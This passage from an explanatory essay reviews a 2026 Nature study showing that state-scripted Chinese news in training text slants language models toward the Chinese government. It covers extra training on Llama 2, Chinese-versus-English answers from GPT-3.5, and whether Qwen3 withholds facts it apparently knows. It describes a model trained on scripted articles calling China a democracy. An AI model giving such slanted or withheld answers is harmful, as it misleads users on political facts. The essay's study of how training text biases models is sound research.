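*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that training text alone can slant a model. The researchers compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of this text.

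To test the effect, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese text, additional training on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or general Chinese web text. They then gave each version the same ordinary post-training in English. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two collections had weaker effects in the same direction.

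When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democracy. Nobody had trained it to avoid the subject or rewarded it for approved answers, yet most audits would count its answer as narrative steering.

Commercial models from outside China show a similar pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time on other subjects. Waight and colleagues can't see what text OpenAI trained the model on, so state media are only one possible cause. Chinese writing produced without state involvement may also be more favourable to China.

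The *Nature* experiments measured how favourable answers were, not whether the models refused or withheld facts. They show that slanted text is enough to produce slanted answers, but not how much of the slant in Qwen or DeepSeek comes from such text.

The 90-question test rules out one version of the rival explanation, at least for the facts the researchers recovered: that censorship kept those facts out of Qwen3's training text altogether.

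Slanted training text is harder to rule out as an explanation. Qwen3's training data may have contained both the official account and the facts, but the official account far more often, and a change of format or a little extra training may have shifted which one it gave. In that case, Qwen3 had the knowledge, but nobody had deliberately trained the model to withhold it. The questions were in English, where Chinese state media should have less influence, but Waight and colleagues found that their extra training affected English answers too.

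Comparing the same model before and after post-training would help separate these causes. Alibaba has published versions of several smaller Qwen3 models from before post-training, so researchers could ask both versions the 90 questions in the same plain-text format. If the earlier version gave the official account just as often as the finished model, the training text would be the more likely source. If the earlier version usually gave the facts and the finished model didn't, the change must have come in post-training.
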